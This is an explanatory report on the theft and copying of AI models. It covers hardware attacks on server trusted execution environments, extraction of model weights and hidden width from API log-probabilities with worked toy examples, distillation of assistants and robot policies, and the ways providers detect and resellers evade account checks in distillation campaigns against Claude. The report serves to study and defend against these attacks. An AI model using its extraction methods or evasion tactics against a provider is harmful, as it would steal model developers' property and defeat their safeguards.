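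The security test also assumes that nobody can read anything inside the TEE, and it covers convolutional layers rather than the kind used in large language models. A competitor may still train an imitation model on the device's answers without touching the protected weights.

### Listening to a server's memory

Researchers have repeatedly shown that TEEs are not perfectly secure. HyperTheft, a 2024 attack listed by the security blog Unmitigated Risk, extracted model weights from changes in encrypted data. In 2025, several teams attacked TEEs by connecting instruments directly to the wires between a server's processor and its memory.

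In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) attacked recent Intel and AMD server processors that use DDR5 memory. These processors encrypt protected data before sending it to the memory chips. The researchers built an interposer, a small board that fits between a memory module and its socket so that an instrument can record the traffic. They spent less than $1,000, using second-hand instruments, tweezers and a simple soldering iron, whereas an earlier estimate had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

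The researchers worked out an Intel key from one signing operation, without breaking the encryption. When these processors write the same data to the same memory address twice, the encrypted result is identical both times. The researchers collected the encrypted forms of values they knew, then recognised those forms when the processor used them in a secret calculation.

Intel's older TEEs for personal computers did not have this weakness, but they could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel changed the encryption so that servers could protect up to a terabyte. This gave server TEEs enough protected memory for AI models, but it also made this attack possible.

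The stolen key signs the statement that identifies which code a TEE is running. With this key, the team could make an unprotected computer pass as a protected one. The team also passed Nvidia's check for protected GPUs while running AI workloads without a TEE. A company that releases its model's decryption key to any machine with a valid statement could therefore send it to an attacker.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that two other attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, had appeared weeks earlier and worked on older DDR4 memory. Replacing old servers with newer ones therefore would not solve the problem.

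AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation because physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection. Intel also considers physical attacks out of scope, and told the researchers that it can't update the memory encryption in current processors. SC Media reported that neither company intended to issue a fix.

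This position is reasonable for a cloud data centre, where guards and locked doors keep strangers away from the machines. It doesn't help a company that installs its model on a customer's server, because the customer has physical access to the machine. After Chuang and colleagues disclosed the attack, some services began checking that a TEE is in a trusted data centre, or accepting only processors on an approved list. A robot maker can't use the location check to protect a robot in somebody's home.

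The researchers tested servers, though, and most phones use a different TEE design, made by Arm. Their results don't show that a $1,000 interposer would work on a phone or a robot. A maker should still check whether a chip's supplier promises any protection against someone who has physical possession of it.

### Twelve years of the Xbox One

Microsoft's Xbox One games console shows that a lock can withstand a device's owners for a long time. The console came out in 2013, and people tried to get past its protections for more than a decade. In March 2026, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented the first successful hardware attack on its start-up program. Pure Xbox (2026) notes that the Microsoft engineer Tony Chen gave a talk in 2019 about the many ways his team had secured the console against attacks that worked on earlier models.

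Gaasedelen also used voltage glitching, but needed two glitches to succeed in quick succession. The first made the processor skip setting up its memory protection. The second disrupted a copying operation so that the processor jumped to data he controlled, as Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) describes. He couldn't see what the console was doing as it started, so he had to develop new tools to time the glitches.

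Requiring two faults makes an attack much harder. If each had the one-in-206 success rate seen on the newer Tesla computer and the two were independent, both would succeed about once in 42,000 attempts. Gaasedelen needed more, with test campaigns of between about 100,000 and millions of restarts, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*.

Microsoft can't repair the flaw on consoles it has already sold, but the attack works only on the original 2013 model. The later Xbox One S and X are unaffected, according to *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Falls After 12 Years* (2026) from The Daily Perspective, a news site that has since closed. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026) describes the method as impractical for widespread use.

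| Target | Reported cost or effort | What the researchers obtained | Can an update repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla touchscreen computer | About $100 of hardware | Root access, heated seats, the car's credentials | No for the chip; Tesla now requires a signature for the seats |
| Tesla Autopilot, 2019 version | About €600 of tools, several months | Code, user data, the car's key | Not the first signature check |
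| Tesla Autopilot, 2023 version | One success in about 206 attempts | Keys, including the one for the weights | Not the first signature check |
| Intel and AMD server TEEs | Less than $1,000 | Signing keys | Not on current Intel processors; AMD plans no fix |
| Xbox One, 2013 model | About 100,000 to millions of restarts | Control during start-up | No |

The Xbox lock lasted well beyond the years in which Microsoft most needed it. It would also have protected most AI models for long enough, since they lose their commercial value much sooner. The attack on the Xbox is hard to repeat, so most owners won't attempt it. That helps Microsoft, but it wouldn't help the maker of an AI model, because a rival needs to break into only one unit.

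## Can a model be rebuilt from its answers?

If a model runs only on its maker's servers, a rival has no device to open and must work from the answers it buys. It can treat those answers as equations and solve for the model's weights, or it can train another model to give similar answers, whether or not the weights match. *From Models to Services* (2026), an overview of security in AI sold as a service, calls the first method exact extraction and the second functional imitation.

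Exact extraction produces a nearly perfect copy of all or part of a model. Researchers have copied whole small models this way, but the most they have extracted from a commercial language model is its last layer. Imitation works on any model that answers questions, but it produces an approximate copy.

### Solving for the weights of a small model

In the mid-2010s, companies such as Amazon and BigML let customers upload data, train a model on it and get predictions through an API. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that someone who could only request predictions could often rebuild the model from them.

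Logistic regression is the easiest case. The model multiplies each of d input numbers by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

The services returned this probability, or confidence value, to many decimal places. An attacker can therefore undo the conversion:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

The attacker chose x and can calculate the left side from the answer, so each query gives one linear equation. There are d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and the bias, so d + 1 queries are enough if no equation can be derived from the others. When d = 2, three queries are enough. The input (0, 0) gives b, (1, 0) gives w₁ + b, and (0, 1) gives w₂ + b.

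On Amazon's service, Tramèr and colleagues extracted one logistic model with 650 queries in 70 seconds and another with 1,485 queries in 149 seconds. Decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, don't reduce to equations like these, so the team used the confidence values to identify which branch an input had reached. They extracted two trees from BigML this way, with 1,150 and 4,013 queries. All four copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. The researchers had trained the originals in their own accounts, so no real product was copied. At BigML's lowest rates, 4,013 queries on a paid model would have cost between about 40 cents and $20, depending on the customer's subscription.

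A service could return only the predicted category and hide the confidence value. The team still built copies that agreed with the original on more than 99% of inputs, but needed up to 100 times as many queries. That increase adds little protection when a full extraction would otherwise take a thousand queries.

### The last layer of a language model

A large language model has far too many weights and non-linear steps for this method. Its final step is simple, though. After processing a text, the model has a list of h numbers, called the hidden vector, and h is the model's hidden width. It multiplies that vector g by a fixed matrix W to get one score for each token, a word or piece of a word that could come next:

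z = W g

The width is typically a few thousand, while the vocabulary may have 32,000 or 100,000 tokens, so all the scores depend on a much shorter list of numbers. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to exploit this.

Take a toy model with three tokens and a width of two. Let the rows of W be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A hidden vector (a, b) then gives the scores (a, b, a + b), so z₃ = z₁ + z₂ in every answer. The attacker doesn't know this, but sends three prompts and receives

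(2, 1, 3), (1, 4, 5) and (3, 5, 8).

The third answer is the sum of the first two. However many prompts the attacker sends, each new answer will be some combination of those two. The answers vary in only two independent directions (they have rank two), so the attacker learns that the hidden width is two.

The attacker can also recover the matrix W, up to a change of basis, from the same answers. Writing (2, 1, 3) and (1, 4, 5) side by side as columns gives a matrix with the rows (2, 1), (1, 4) and (3, 5). This is W multiplied by G, the invertible 2 by 2 matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 4). More queries of this kind can't distinguish W from WG, because a model with the matrix WG and the hidden vectors G⁻¹g would give exactly the same scores.

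Real scores contain rounding errors, so an extra answer is never a perfect combination of earlier ones. Carlini and colleagues instead measured how much the answers varied in each direction and looked for a sudden drop. On Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. On the smallest GPT-2, which has an official width of 768, it came at 757, and they then found that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

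No commercial API showed the full list of scores. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but its "logit bias" setting let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. By raising the scores of a few tokens at a time, the team could bring any token into the top five and calculate its original score.

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
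|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had given permission for the attack and confirmed that all five widths were right, but it asked the team not to publish the width of the gpt-3.5-turbo models. That width stayed secret only briefly, because Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta had independently found the same weakness. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), they estimated the width at about 4,096, using queries that cost less than $1,000.

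The last layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 65B, an open-weight model on which Carlini's team tested the method, it has about 262 million weights (32,000 × 8,192), or 0.4% of the total. Nobody can run this layer without the earlier ones that produce the hidden vectors.

### How the providers closed the gap

The researchers had known of the method since 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. They notified the affected companies that December. Google changed its API after the usual 90 days and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, according to the team's blog post on *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Both companies restricted queries that combine log-probabilities with logit bias. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models weren't exposed.

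The attack is still possible under the restriction, but Carlini and colleagues estimate that it costs about ten times as much. They also describe slower methods that need no log-probabilities.

Providers have since hidden more of their models' output. By October 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still returning log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, 2025). *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes that providers who want to keep offering scores alter them slightly, so that an attacker can no longer estimate the rank. The alterations have to be small enough to leave the model useful.

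*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, shows that 20 log-probabilities from a single call are enough to identify the number format in which a model calculates its scores. They found that GPT-4 used 32-bit numbers and GPT-4o a 16-bit format. This might be of some interest to a competitor, but it is far from enough to rebuild the model.

### Why the method stops there

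The rank argument works because the final step is a plain multiplication. The layers before it contain many non-linear steps, which compare parts of the text with one another, rescale the results and suppress some values, so the layers' outputs are not a fixed combination of their inputs. According to the team's blog post, a single non-linear step is enough to break the method.

An attacker can at least reduce the ambiguity in the last layer, at some expense. Most models scale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the final multiplication. In the toy model, this would put every (a, b) on a circle, so the scores would lie on an ellipse within the plane z₃ = z₁ + z₂. An attacker who finds the ellipse can rule out most of the possible matrices G.

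Fitting an ellipse in d dimensions takes about d(d + 3)/2 answers, which is 5 for the toy model and nearly 1.2 million for babbage-002. In their 2025 paper, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that the queries would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and more than $16 million for a model with 70 billion weights priced like GPT-4 Turbo. Extrapolating from much smaller cases, they also estimated that fitting an ellipse for a model of that size would take thousands of years on their equipment, though a better algorithm could shorten that time.

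### Work on deeper layers

Cryptographers have attacked the inner layers of neural networks much as they attack ciphers, by choosing inputs and watching how the outputs change. Much of this work concerns networks built from ReLU units, which output zero until their input passes a threshold. The network is linear between thresholds, so an attacker who can locate them can solve for the weights piece by piece.

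Rebuilding a network is harder when it returns only a category. Ito, Miura and Todo showed in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) that a single unit that is almost always active can block the attack, because the attacker has to catch the unit switching off, which becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. Their method gets around this by working across layers. *Normal Alignment* (2026) improves the step that determines which weights are positive and which are negative once their sizes are known.

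Language models are built from transformer blocks, which combine such a network with attention, the mechanism that compares parts of the text. Attention has no thresholds to look for, so in 2026 several groups found other ways to extract its weights. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) proved that queries can recover attention weights in a simplified setting. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multi-Head Softmax Attention Models* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) addressed the case where several attention units work in parallel.

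Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, then recovered an entire block. They first measured the combined effect of all the attention units, used it to isolate and solve the ReLU-type network behind them, and then separated the attention units from one another. The largest block had 1,049,088 weights and took about 268,000 queries in most number formats, or roughly one for every four weights. This was possible because each answer contained 256 numbers. All 72 runs succeeded. Even with coarse 16-bit numbers, the rebuilt block's output differed from the original's by no more than 0.82%.

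The attacker in the experiment had access that no API customer has. The researchers fed the block any list of numbers and read its complete numerical output. A customer sends text and gets text back, and the text passes through dozens of blocks in a row. The test blocks also had random weights instead of trained ones. Lin and colleagues, whose work the Tsinghua researchers compare with their own, have extracted several layers at once, but only from small synthetic models and with unusually precise arithmetic.

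The result matters more for systems that do expose a model's intermediate numbers. Some privacy schemes split the calculation between provider and customer, and show the customer these numbers in shuffled order. Guessing the order of hundreds of numbers is hopeless, but Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, found a way to line the shuffled numbers up again. They recovered close approximations of the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia-70M for about $1 in queries. This is relevant to robot makers that divide a model between a secure processor and an ordinary one, because the ordinary one handles the same kind of numbers.

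Other theoretical work tries to find any model with nearly the same probabilities, rather than recover the original weights. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) reports that the regularity in the toy example has a counterpart across whole sequences of text. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) proves that an algorithm can learn any model with approximately this structure, using a number of queries that grows polynomially, much more slowly than exponentially. That many queries can still cost too much. The proof also assumes that the attacker can see the scores of all tokens, but APIs that return scores usually give only the top 5 or 20.

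### Training a copy on the answers

Someone who only wants a model that does the same work can use distillation without obtaining the original's weights. The original is called the teacher, and the copy is called the student. Training adjusts the student's weights to minimize the loss, which measures how much the student's answers differ from the teacher's.

If the teacher's full probabilities are available, the usual loss at each position in the text is

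L = Σ p(v) ln(p(v) / q(v)),

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero only when the two agree completely. Suppose the teacher completes "The door is" with "open" at 0.7, "shut" at 0.2 and "ajar" at 0.1, while the student's probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss is about 0.085, and training corrects all three probabilities at once.

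An API customer generally sees only the text that the teacher wrote. The loss is then

L = −Σ ln q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the token that the teacher wrote at position t, and the sum runs over the answer. If the teacher wrote "open", training raises the student's probability for "open", but nothing in that answer indicates whether the right figure is 0.7 or 0.99.

With enough answers, a student trained only on text could learn the same thing as one trained on the teacher's full probabilities. Averaged over everything the teacher might write, the two losses differ only by a constant that doesn't depend on the student, so they have the same minimum. But to estimate the teacher's 0.1 probability for "ajar" to within about 0.01, the student would need about 900 answers to the same prompt (0.1 × 0.9 / 0.01²), while one response that included the probabilities would give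 the exact value. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the common name "dark knowledge" for what the student misses when it sees only text.

According to *SODA* (2026), the standard way to copy a proprietary model (the teacher) is to train a new model (the student) on the teacher's text answers, because this method is simple and stable. A newer variant adds another model that learns to score the teacher's answers above the student's, and the student is trained to raise its own score.

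An API that shows a few log-probabilities falls in between. If the visible tokens account for 98% of the probability, only the distribution of the remaining 2% is uncertain. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) calculates exactly how much uncertainty such a list leaves. It also cautions that matching the teacher's probabilities more closely at each token won't necessarily make a student model better at the teacher's tasks.

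### How close is the copy?

Carlini and colleagues distinguish accuracy from fidelity. A copy has high accuracy if it does as well as the original on some set of tasks, and high fidelity if it gives the same answers on all inputs, including the wrong ones. Two models that each score 80% on a test have equal accuracy but could disagree on as many as 40% of the questions if they fail on different ones. A competitor mostly wants accuracy, while someone who plans to search the copy for weaknesses in the original needs fidelity.

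Tramèr and colleagues used two measures of how often a copy disagrees with the original model. Test error is the share of realistic inputs on which the two disagree, and uniform error is the same share for inputs drawn at random from everything the model accepts. A copy trained on ordinary questions can have a low test error but a high uniform error.

Neither measure suits a chatbot very well, because the same model can word its answer differently each time. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) instead tests whether an adversary with limited resources can tell the student's answers from the teacher's. This test is demanding, because a student that is just as useful as the teacher could still fail it through small habits of style.

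How closely a copy matches the original model depends first on the questions the copier asks. Where those questions leave something out, the copy relies on its earlier training. In its review of earlier attacks, *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes attempts to choose informative questions automatically and, when copiers had no suitable data, to generate inputs with another network.

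*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) started with 5,231 prompts and allowed copiers up to four times as many queries, so that they could ask again when an answer was poor. The students became more accurate as the query budget rose, but the gains shrank as the defender distorted the teacher's answers more heavily. At the strongest distortion settings, extra queries made almost no difference.

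*Not All Disagreement Is Learnable* (2026) found a similar limit even with no defence in place. It had student models with four billion weights write their own answers, then used the teacher's probabilities to correct selected tokens. Correcting 5% or 10% of the tokens often worked as well as correcting 30% or 50%, and some scores fell with the larger share. An API customer who sees only text couldn't use this method, but the result suggests that the number of queries or tokens is a poor guide to how much a copier has gained.

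The student's ability also matters, and the best choice of teacher can depend on it. A small model may be unable to follow a long chain of reasoning however many examples it sees, while a strong model already has most of the skills and only needs to be shown how to apply them. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) compared teachers that reason briefly with teachers that reason at length, on 15 tasks and under several limits on the length of the student's answers. The smallest student, with 0.5 billion weights, did better with the teacher that reasoned at length under every limit, while the largest, with 7 billion, did better with the brief one even when its answers could run to 4,000 tokens.

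A narrow task is much cheaper to copy than a general assistant, because a few thousand examples can cover most of the inputs the copy will receive. *LLM Rationale Distillation for Spacecraft Mechanism Health Monitoring* (2026) used explanations bought from several large models to train small ones that detect faults in spacecraft mechanisms. The explanations cost about 115 yuan (roughly $16) in total, although three of the large models had to stop early when the budget ran out. Query charges that low don't deter copying. A rival that wants a general assistant has to cover programming, law, medicine and everything else that customers ask about, so it needs far more answers, which gives the provider more chances to detect the copying through account checks.

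### Copying the way a robot moves

A robot's control policy is the function that turns sensor readings into motor commands. In principle, an observer can copy it by the same two methods.

Some policies are simple enough to solve. A common controller for a single joint calculates the turning force as

τ = k₁(θ* − θ) − k₂ω,

where θ* is the joint's target angle, θ is its actual angle and ω is its speed. The only unknowns are k₁ and k₂. One measurement with the joint held still away from its target gives k₁, and another with the joint moving through its target gives k₂. This is the logistic regression attack without the logarithm.

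Walking policies are usually neural networks, so a copier would train a student network on recordings instead. Training typically minimizes the squared difference between the student's motor commands and the original's, summed over the recording. The robot's owner has some advantages over someone copying a chatbot. The policy outputs exact numbers instead of a sample of text. If it sets 12 leg motors 50 times a second, which is plausible for a robot dog, an hour of walking gives 180,000 input–output pairs. The maker doesn't charge for these pairs, and can't see the owner collecting them if the robot is offline.

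All this assumes that the owner can record both the sensor readings and the commands, which usually requires root access. Someone with only a video of the robot can see how it moved but has to guess what its sensors measured and how hard each motor pushed.

Small errors can also compound in a copied policy, a problem that a copied chatbot mostly avoids. Each movement affects what the robot senses next, so a small error can put the student in a position that appears nowhere in the recordings of the original. If the student had a 1% chance of such an error at each step and could never recover, it would complete 100 steps without one only about 37% of the time. The copier can reduce the problem by letting the student control the robot, recording the sensor readings where it goes wrong, and feeding them to the original to see what it would have done. That again requires control over the robot's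 inputs. A rival with a heavier or taller robot would have to retrain the policy anyway, because the same commands would move a different body differently.

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) take in camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and produce movements. Companies and universities train them on large collections of demonstrations, each consisting of images, an instruction and the correct actions. Someone who records a VLA at work in order to copy it collects data in the same form.

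*Benchmarking Without Teaching* (2026) proposes a way to protect demonstrations that their owner wants to publish. The owner makes small changes to the images and leaves the instructions and actions unchanged. A new model trained on the altered images learns to rely on the changes, so it does worse on ordinary images. The data can still be used to test existing models, because the method tries to keep their predictions nearly the same. But the owner has to alter the images before anyone else gets them, and a customer who records a robot's work through its own cameras, or through an added one, has unaltered images from the start.

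Nobody seems to have published a case of copying a commercial robot's walking policy or VLA from its behaviour and running the copy on a real machine. Security researchers have looked more at other leaks. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in robots that run on large AI models, cites work on membership inference against VLAs, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular recording was in the training data. There is little doubt that copying a policy from behaviour can work, since robots already learn from human demonstrations in the same way. But nobody has publicly measured how many hours of recording a good copy would take, or how much worse it would be than the original.

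The lack of examples may also be because imitation has rarely been necessary. Anyone who copies a robot's files, as researchers did with Unitree's Go2 and G1, can take the policy itself if it is stored as an ordinary file, and has no reason to spend weeks training an imitation. Imitation becomes worthwhile when the maker keeps the policy on a server or in well-protected hardware, and few of the robots that outsiders have opened so far were protected that well.

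## How well do account checks and monitoring stop copying by rivals?

A rival that wants to copy a model from its answers has to get access as a customer would and collect a large number of answers. The provider's first defence is to keep rivals from opening accounts and to detect accounts that are collecting answers for training.

### What a provider can check

When someone signs up, a provider can estimate their country from their network address, send a code to their phone, check their payment card and ask for proof of identity. It can block people in countries it doesn't serve and set a rate limit, which caps how much each account can request in a given time. OpenAI's services agreement also forbids business customers to trade API keys or get around rate limits.

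An identity check shows who opened an account, but not what they will do with the answers. DJI had the same problem with pilots who unlocked a no-fly zone from a verified account. AI providers therefore also monitor traffic. They use classifiers, programs trained to recognise a type of request, to look for prompts that seem intended to collect training data. They also look for links between accounts, such as a shared payment card or requests that start and stop at the same times.

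The individual requests in a copying campaign often look ordinary. Anthropic published an approximation of one it had seen repeatedly, a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. Plenty of honest customers want the same thing. The request became suspicious only because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

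A provider can't simply block suspicious requests one at a time without also blocking many honest ones. As an invented example, suppose it receives a billion requests a day, three million of them from distillers, and its classifier catches 90% of the distillers' requests but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 2.7 million requests correctly and nearly 10 million wrongly, so about four in five flagged requests would come from honest customers. A provider that judges a group of linked accounts together can examine thousands of requests, and is much less likely to mistake a coincidence for a coordinated campaign. Distillers therefore try to make their accounts hard to link.

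### Three campaigns against Claude

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and its answer.

MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, mostly about coding and using software tools. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, accounted for over 3.4 million, on coding, data analysis, vision and operating a computer. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation.

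DeepSeek's accounts had over 150,000 exchanges with Claude, less than 1% of the total. In some, Claude graded answers against a set of criteria, and the grades could help train another model. The accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times.

Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched data attached to Moonshot's requests with the public profiles of senior staff. It linked the third campaign to MiniMax partly by comparing the timing with the company's published product plans.

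MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic within 24 hours to collect data from it, though training and releasing a copy takes longer than a day.

The laboratories got access through resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts on Anthropic's own API and on the cloud platforms that also sell Claude. When Anthropic banned one account, the reseller replaced it with another. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and mixed the laboratories' distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the distillation harder to detect. Anthropic responded with new classifiers and stricter checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, the types that fraudsters had exploited most.

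### OpenAI's letter and Google's report

OpenAI had made a similar accusation eleven days earlier, in a letter to the US House Select Committee on China. It wrote that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through "obfuscated third-party routers", according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. OpenAI said DeepSeek's staff had also written code to collect outputs automatically. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI had found new methods designed to evade its defences.

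OpenAI's letter also mentioned other Chinese model providers and university laboratories, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). The universities' intent is harder to judge, because researchers also collect large numbers of a model's answers to study how it behaves.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on the same day as OpenAI's letter, describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts apparently meant to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the campaign in real time. It attributed such attempts to private companies and researchers around the world, so the problem isn't confined to the Chinese laboratories that Anthropic named.

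A distiller who loses access to one company's model can move to another's. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about suspected distillers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry organisation they founded with Microsoft (Bloomberg, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China*, 2026).

### Larger campaigns after the first bans

On 10 June, Anthropic wrote to two US senators that operators linked to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company behind the Qwen models, had used about 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026). News of the letter came out two weeks later in reports including Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026).

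In September, Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories.

| Laboratory | Exchanges disclosed in February 2026 | Exchanges disclosed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
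| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime | None | No count |

The two Alibaba counts overlap in May and early June, so they can't be added. But even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the letter fell within the later count, more than 122 million would remain for the eight weeks after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day. This suggests the account checks worked poorly, because either Alibaba's campaign grew after Anthropic had discovered it or Anthropic's first count missed a large part of it.

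Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, but Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some accounts in these pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several laboratories bought access from the same resellers.

Rate limits are weak against a customer with thousands of accounts. In the spring campaign, Alibaba averaged only about 26 exchanges per account per day, and Xiaomi about 13. On its busiest day, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly one every 100 seconds from each account. Even that rate might not stand out among customers who run coding agents all day.

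The September findings also describe a newer method that is harder to monitor. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them. It saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The requests went through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. Because customers had written the requests for their own purposes, they lacked the repetitive structure that had exposed the earlier campaigns. DeepSeek did much the same with requests from some of its customers who used coding tools.

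Two other laboratories used intermediaries. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, which required no Claude account. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted to collect the customers' conversations, which is plausible because a company has few other reasons to set up a reseller that leaves out its own products. A provider can close a reseller's accounts, but the reseller keeps the conversations it has already saved.

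Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and ban the accounts as a group. It can also require account holders to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or access from an unsupported country.

Some defences changed what the distillers did. Zhipu tried to collect answers about cybersecurity from Fable, Anthropic's best publicly available model, but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. It then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's model, which its staff considered less protected. Anthropic saw no attempts against its Mythos models, which are not open to the general public.

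### The resale market

Uren (2026) explains in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* how resellers get past each of the sign-up checks. They supply foreign phone numbers, arrange payment in Chinese currency and route requests through other countries. If the provider asks for identification, they generate false documents. If it asks for a live face check, agents may travel to low-income countries and recruit people to pass it. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes a division of labour in which some firms acquire accounts in bulk, others pass phone checks and others create false identities.

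In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group found hackers using free software to automatically register premium accounts, pass the phone check and cancel the subscription straight away. Resellers could use the same tools. They also use stolen API keys. The provider's identity check doesn't stop this, because the key belongs to a real customer who has already passed the check.

Resellers advertise openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram, according to *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026). An occupant of a Beijing office building told The Information that six of the building’s roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude and similar models (*How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*). The size of the whole market is unclear. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) gives 80,000 in its headline but "over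 10,800" in its summary, and the two figures may count different things.

Reseller prices are better evidence of how well the account checks work. Uren reports discounts of 70% to 90% from the provider's price. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) tracked 49 resellers and found a typical discount of 97.8% at the cheapest. One package included $3,333 of Claude usage for 425 yuan, or about $60. If the checks were a serious obstacle, resellers should charge more than the provider, because they have to replace banned accounts.

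Resellers can charge so little partly because they use free trial credits and stolen cards, and share one subscription among several customers. Some also sell their customers' conversations to laboratories for distillation. Others cheat by charging for an expensive model and sending the request to a cheaper one, so the real discount may be smaller than advertised. A laboratory that buys from such a reseller could train on the wrong model's answers.

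Still, the discounts suggest that resellers lose less to bans than they gain from fraud and selling data. The discounts also make a large campaign affordable for a distiller. If an exchange cost 5 cents at the official price (an invented figure), Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges would cost $1.44 million, or $288,000 at an 80% discount.

Uren expects American efforts to disrupt the reseller market to have little effect because it has so many customers. Students, professors, programmers and hobbyists also use resellers, and their money would keep the account farms in business even if the laboratories stopped buying.

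Some Chinese companies can get access through foreign subsidiaries instead of resellers. OpenAI and Google confirmed that they provide advanced AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), which cited the Financial Times. OpenAI said it prohibits direct access from China but allows some companies with Chinese ownership to use its services from supported countries. Anthropic excludes such subsidiaries, so it has to check a customer's ownership as well as its location, and ownership is harder to check.

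### Who holds the evidence

Almost all the detailed evidence comes from the companies that made the accusations. They hold the account records, and outsiders can't examine them. They also have a commercial interest in stopping cheaper competitors. Anthropic has a policy interest as well, because it supports American export controls on advanced chips. It argues that the progress of Chinese laboratories doesn't prove the controls have failed, because much of that progress depends on distillation.

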